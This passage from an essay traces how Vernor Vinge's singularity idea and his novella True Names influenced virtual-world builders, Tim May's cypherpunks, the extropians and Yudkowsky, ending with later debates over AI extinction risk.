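Hanson also disputed the stronger claim that a superhuman mind would be beyond understanding. He answered Vinge's goldfish comparison by arguing that goldfish don't understand us because they can't form abstract ideas, which people can do, and that groups of people manage systems no single member understands. Damien Sullivan similarly argued that a new computer with a fast processor and a large memory differs from an old one only in degree, whereas any computer differs in kind from a wristwatch. He saw no reason to think anything stands as far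 above us as a computer does above a watch.

Sullivan's argument applies to a person with enough time and memory. He acknowledged that some ideas might have too many parts for a human mind to hold. Someone with eighty years to live will never understand an idea that takes a thousand years to explain, even if a human could understand it in principle.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He kept the strong claim as an intuition, but said that over the past five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with enormously more going on beneath it. Such a mind would resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge was prepared to defend the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, which is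 much weaker than saying that nothing can be known about the future. Hanson found it hard to object to this claim. Vinge even said that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death.

Another reason to doubt that we could understand such a mind has little to do with its intelligence. Shanahan (2012) takes up Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes biology, values and culture, and an artificial mind that had redesigned itself might share even less with us than a lion does. Hanson's point about abstract thought doesn't remove this doubt, because a person might follow every step by which Blumenthal's successors learned to do without antimatter and still not see why it bored them.

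All of this applies only to people who stay as they are. Michael Lorrey objected on the extropians' mailing list that anyone whose own mind grew during the change would see further ahead at each stage, so the singularity would recede like a horizon and they would never reach it. Vinge's friend in robotics had said much the same.

Vinge agreed that the singularity would look more like a horizon to somebody who became greater than human. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as big as the one from chimpanzee to human, far more than the mind's innate flexibility has had to cope with before. He also doubted that someone who went through this change would be the same person at the end. An embryo grows into a child without a break, he wrote, but the change is so large that a moving horizon doesn't seem to describe it.

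This is a fair worry about survival, but it doesn't make the future unintelligible. If a mind at each stage can understand the next one, somebody understands each step, even if it isn't the person who set out. But Lorrey's answer requires people to keep up. Blumenthal was at the front of progress until he dropped out, and he can only guess what came next.

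## What hackers, cypherpunks and transhumanists took from the stories

Vinge's earliest enthusiasts mostly wanted the Other Plane, where strangers could meet and do business under false names, while the people who debated him in 1998 wanted to know about superhuman minds.

### Builders of virtual worlds

In 1985 Lucasfilm Games began work on Habitat, one of the first attempts at a large commercial virtual world. Its designers, Morningstar and Farmer, write in *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (1990) that *True Names* was a notable inspiration, along with childhood make-believe, role-playing games and other influences they could no longer tell apart. Abbate adds that the game's currency carried Vinge's likeness.

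Habitat had to run on the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer, over a 300-baud telephone link, whereas Vinge had given his warlocks about 50,000 baud. The designers therefore sent descriptions instead of pictures. The central computer would send a tree's location to a player's machine, which drew the tree from artwork it already had. Vinge had explained the Other Plane in a similar way, except that its users imagine the scenes from the descriptions. The prototype grew to about 20,000 locations, where players could trade, marry, found religions and wage wars.

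Morningstar and Farmer wrote that nobody knew how to make a program close to the complexity of a real person. So instead of trying to build a Mailman, or even a DON.MAC, they used the computer to connect real people with each other.

Danny Hillis, who invented an influential parallel supercomputer called the Connection Machine in 1983, recommended the novella in a footnote to a 1992 article. He was arguing that shared parallel computers would make rich virtual worlds possible, and that children might one day earn their living in them. Abbate, who reports the footnote, points out that Hillis doesn't say Vinge inspired his work. The footnote shows little more than that he thought well of the story by 1992.

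Mark Pesce, who helped create VRML, a standard for interactive 3D graphics, wrote in an essay dated 1999 that people had devoted their careers to realizing Vinge's vision and that he was one of them. He was describing his own motives, but years later and for a book that celebrates *True Names*.

The book was *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier* (2001), which reprints the story with eleven essays, among them Minsky's afterword and a report on Habitat. Its contributors are people the story impressed, so it can't show how many computer scientists read *True Names* and forgot it. In the mid-1990s, Kevin Kelly had called the novella a cult classic among hackers in *Wired* and written that many Net veterans credited it with shaping their ideas about how to run the network, but he didn't name any of those veterans.

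Publishers Weekly's review of the Vinge collection, written after the 11 September 2001 attacks, praised the testimonials but found the politics badly unbalanced. About a quarter of the essayists were "crypto-anarchists", who saw secrecy as the only defence against a surveillance state. The reviewer objected that secrecy also protects terrorists and tyrants.

### Tim May and the cypherpunks

The best known of these crypto-anarchists was Tim May, a physicist who retired from the chip maker Intel in 1986, aged 34. That year he came across a photocopy of *True Names* that people were passing around. May (1994) described this to the cypherpunks' mailing list after meeting Vinge at a party, where he made a point of telling Vinge how much the story had mattered to his own idea of "crypto anarchy".

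The idea took shape over the next two years. Epstein (2018) recounts in *Tim May, Father of 'Crypto Anarchy,' Is Dead at 66* that Morningstar, the Habitat designer, introduced May in 1987 to Phil Salin, an economist building an online marketplace for information. May thought people would pay for secrets, such as the plans of a bomber, rather than for advice on surfboards. But a buyer who paid by credit card would reveal his identity. The next day May dug out a 1985 article by the cryptographer David Chaum.

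In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum warned that computers were robbing people of control over information about themselves. He proposed that each person carry a small "card computer" to handle payments and other transactions. May needed the cryptography in this scheme that hid the purchaser's identity. The warlocks of *True Names* have false names and encrypted messages, but Vinge never explains how they could pay one another without leaving a trail. May later described his idea, in words Abbate quotes, as "a cryptographically based version of Vinge's True Names".

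In 1988 May wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992), a short text that he handed out at a cryptography conference and a hackers' conference. It predicts that two people will be able to do business "without ever knowing the True Name, or legal identity, of the other". May capitalizes "True Name" and explains what it means, which suggests that he took the term from Vinge. He admitted that the same technology would help people sell national secrets and stolen goods, and even run markets for assassinations, but he didn't think this would stop its spread.

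Sources differ on how much of this came from Vinge. Epstein, who interviewed May in 2017, credits Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, Salin and Chaum, and doesn't mention Vinge. May's own writing from the 1990s is better evidence, since it is much closer to the events. May (1994), in *The Cyphernomicon*, his long guide to the movement, lists *True Names* and Rand together as motivation for crypto anarchy. On 9 January 1995, May told the mailing list that the novella had played an explicit role in the cypherpunks' early motivation. He added that Vinge knew this and was "generally pleased", though only May reports that Vinge was pleased. In the same message, May also gave major roles to Chaum and to several other novelists, including John Brunner and Neal Stephenson.

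Other cypherpunks knew the story too. Their mailing list began in September 1992, and Hughes (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, made "True Names" the theme of the February 1994 meeting in California, which was about pseudonyms in virtual environments. Hal Finney, who later compared people among superhumans to butterflies, was also on the list. In *Vinge reference in Moving Mars*, Finney (1995) passed on a joke from a Greg Bear novel, in which young people call working and playing under fake names "Vernoring".

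By then the novella was out of print, and a subscriber asked whether anyone had scanned it. Although May's manifesto had ended by promising to cut the barbed wire around intellectual property, he told the subscriber to try used bookshops, because a scan would be a lot of work and would "bring on heat" (May 1995).

### How a false name earns trust

May's plan depends on strangers being willing to trade with people they can't identify. *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* describes pseudonyms that last for years and that others can't forge or link to their owners' true names.

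Public-key cryptography makes the first two possible. A user generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other under an invented name, say Erythrina. She signs every message with the secret key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the same key signed them all, but neither key reveals who she is. If she pays her debts and delivers what she sells, the people she deals with can vouch for Erythrina. After a few years, strangers will offer Erythrina better terms than they would offer a newcomer. She would lose that advantage if she cheated, so she has a reason to be honest even though no court could find her.

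A good reputation gives a trader using a pseudonym a financial reason to stay honest only if it is worth more than she could gain by cheating. Suppose it earns her an extra $1,000 a year and she expects to use it for ten more years. It is then worth at most $10,000 to her, and a single $50,000 fraud would pay better, because she can start again under another name. Her customers can protect themselves by keeping deals small and distrusting newcomers, but this is hard on honest newcomers.

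May knew that reputation would not be enough for every contract. In *The Cyphernomicon* he expects some contract killings, as a last resort for enforcing deals that courts won't, and says this makes sense in game theory. But a death threat only works against someone who can be found, so better pseudonyms would make it less useful.

*True Names* points to two other weaknesses. Whoever controls a name also controls its reputation, so the Coven keeps dealing with DON.MAC when no person is behind the name any longer. The police also find Pollack without breaking his encryption, although May's manifesto promised that dealings over networks would be untraceable.

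### Is *True Names* an anarcho-capitalist story?

May called crypto anarchy the online form of anarcho-capitalism, a stateless society in which people settle everything by private contract. Abbate thinks he misreads the novella by finding such a society in it. She argues that the warlocks have little respect for private property and that their world looks more like a technocracy, ruled by whoever has the best hardware and the most skill. She also objects to May's politics, because he had very little faith in democracy and wrote as if technology were neutral, when his own plan would give power to technologists.

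She is mostly right about the novella. The Coven preys on banks as well as government departments, and the two heroes give up their power because they would make worse rulers than the government. Neither point suggests that people could do without government. But May was describing the economy he hoped to build with Chaum's methods at least as much as he was interpreting Vinge.

Libertarians have found a moral in the ending of *True Names*. In *A cyberspace, cyberpunk landmark*, written for the Libertarian Futurist Society, Grossberg and Hibbert treat the American government as the story's central adversary and admire the heroes for refusing to become tyrants. The heroes do refuse, but the government is a far less dangerous adversary than the Mailman, which they defeat with computers the government lends them.

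May had better support in Vinge's other fiction, which Abbate doesn't discuss. When the same subscriber asked for similar stories, May recommended a shorter work, "The Ungoverned", along with *The Peace War* and *Marooned in Realtime*. The last has an openly libertarian setting, and its detective, Brierson, can hardly imagine a situation strange enough to make him argue for government.

The society's awards also recognised the novels first. *The Peace War* was a finalist for its Prometheus Award for libertarian science fiction in 1985, and *Marooned in Realtime* won in 1987. *True Names* entered the Hall of Fame, which is for older works, in 2007. Even the society's reviewer, Varga, called it a monumental disappointment that the victorious rebels in *The Peace War* speak fondly of the present-day United States, and was relieved to find nothing similar in the sequel. The novels had admirers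 beyond libertarians, and Blaschke notes that both were nominated for the Hugo, science fiction's best-known prize.

May told Vinge that he thought of encryption as "bobbling" data, sealing it in a sphere that outsiders can't get into, and reports that Vinge was amused. The comparison also fits the plot of *The Peace War*, in which cheap computing breaks the Peace Authority's monopoly on bobbles. The United States had restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition since 1976, and May expected cheap computing to have a similar effect on those restrictions. Strong encryption did become widely and legally available, but Abbate observes that governments went on enforcing their laws.

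In an undated message to the list, May claimed that Vinge shared his belief that strong cryptography brought a stateless market society close. Vinge was more moderate in *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview with Reason. He praised free markets and worried about governments building surveillance into computers, but he expected governments to survive. He thought they would have to give people an illusion of freedom to keep the economy going, and that the illusion might have to become very like real freedom.

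### The extropians and page 47

The cypherpunks and the extropians knew each other well. Whitaker (1994), in *(Fwd) PARTY*, invited both mailing lists to his house the night before the first extropian conference. According to May, Whitaker was also the main person forwarding cypherpunk messages to Vinge. In an account of his own party with Vinge that July, quoted in another subscriber's reply (1994), May mentions that Vinge was curious about the extropians. The extropians had evidently heard of Vinge well before he knew much about them.

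Max More, who helped found the extropian movement, read *True Names* in 1987 and *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989, according to *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, which he wrote after Vinge's death in March 2024. He enjoyed the libertarian background of *The Peace War* and was fascinated by the long view of the future in *Marooned in Realtime*. He doesn't say that the books gave the extropians their programme. He regrets never pressing Vinge to have his body frozen for possible revival, which suggests that extropians treated living to see such a future as a practical matter.

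The word "singularity" spread faster than Vinge's definition of it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, who had discussed crypto anarchy with May the year before. The quoted passage describes the Singularity as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up, and doesn't mention superhuman minds. By 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was joking about an illness whose sufferers talk excitedly about the Singularity and call microelectronics a doomed industry.

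Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, complained about this drift in a 2000 letter to a programmers' magazine, and reposted the letter online the next year (Yudkowsky 2001). He wrote that infinite curves had displaced the original meaning, and admitted that he had half-seriously contributed to the change. He had asked what happens if computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research themselves. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The total time for endless doublings is only four years, so on paper the speed becomes infinite by then, though real machines would run into physical limits first.

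Yudkowsky had taken that meaning directly from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalls borrowing Vinge's 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library and reading on page 47 that human history would reach a kind of singularity. He thought Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

The passage that did this is nonfiction. In it Vinge says that when he tried as a writer to extrapolate technology in a straightforward way, he found himself falling into an abyss. The passage repeats part of the *Omni* column, but it describes the singularity as a place where "new models must be applied" instead of comparing it to the centre of a black hole. That sounds slightly more hopeful, since somebody might find the new models, although the sentence still ends with the world passing beyond our understanding.

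By September 1998 Yudkowsky no longer took his own survival for granted. He was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but he thought they might take people apart for their atoms if efficiency required it. He was prepared for his work to end in human extinction, and he still saw no reason to delay. He argued that humanity was certain to die out eventually, and that some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction. He wrote that his dedication would hardly change as the probabilities of the various outcomes moved between 0 and 90 per cent.

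This argument works only if waiting can't improve the odds. Bostrom wrote that same year that a superintelligence's values depend on whether its builders make a mistake. If he was right, a generation that waited until it knew how to avoid the mistake would have much better odds. Yudkowsky eventually adopted the opposite policy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and call for an international halt to its development.

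### The 1983 column and the fear of extinction

In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement. Klainerman, writing in October 2026, says that warning really originated in Vinge's *Omni* column, forty years before the statement.

The column is a poor fit because its central passage is about a world beyond understanding and predicts no deaths from AI. The passage also doesn't mention machines that improve their own design, which Klainerman presents as the mechanism behind Vinge's prediction. That idea comes from I. J. Good, who also raised the question of control, so Good has a better claim to be the origin.

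The meaning of the black hole metaphor has also changed. In 1983 Vinge used it for something people can't see into, which is a separate matter from whether they can still turn back. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who declared in February 2025 that we are on the event horizon of the singularity, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that June that we are already past it. Klainerman takes both men to mean a point of no return.

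Vinge never concluded that extinction was the likely outcome. In the 2007 interview he named nuclear war between states as the most likely threat to human existence. He said the Singularity might be "the most likely of the noncatastrophes", but he did not guarantee that it would be pleasant.
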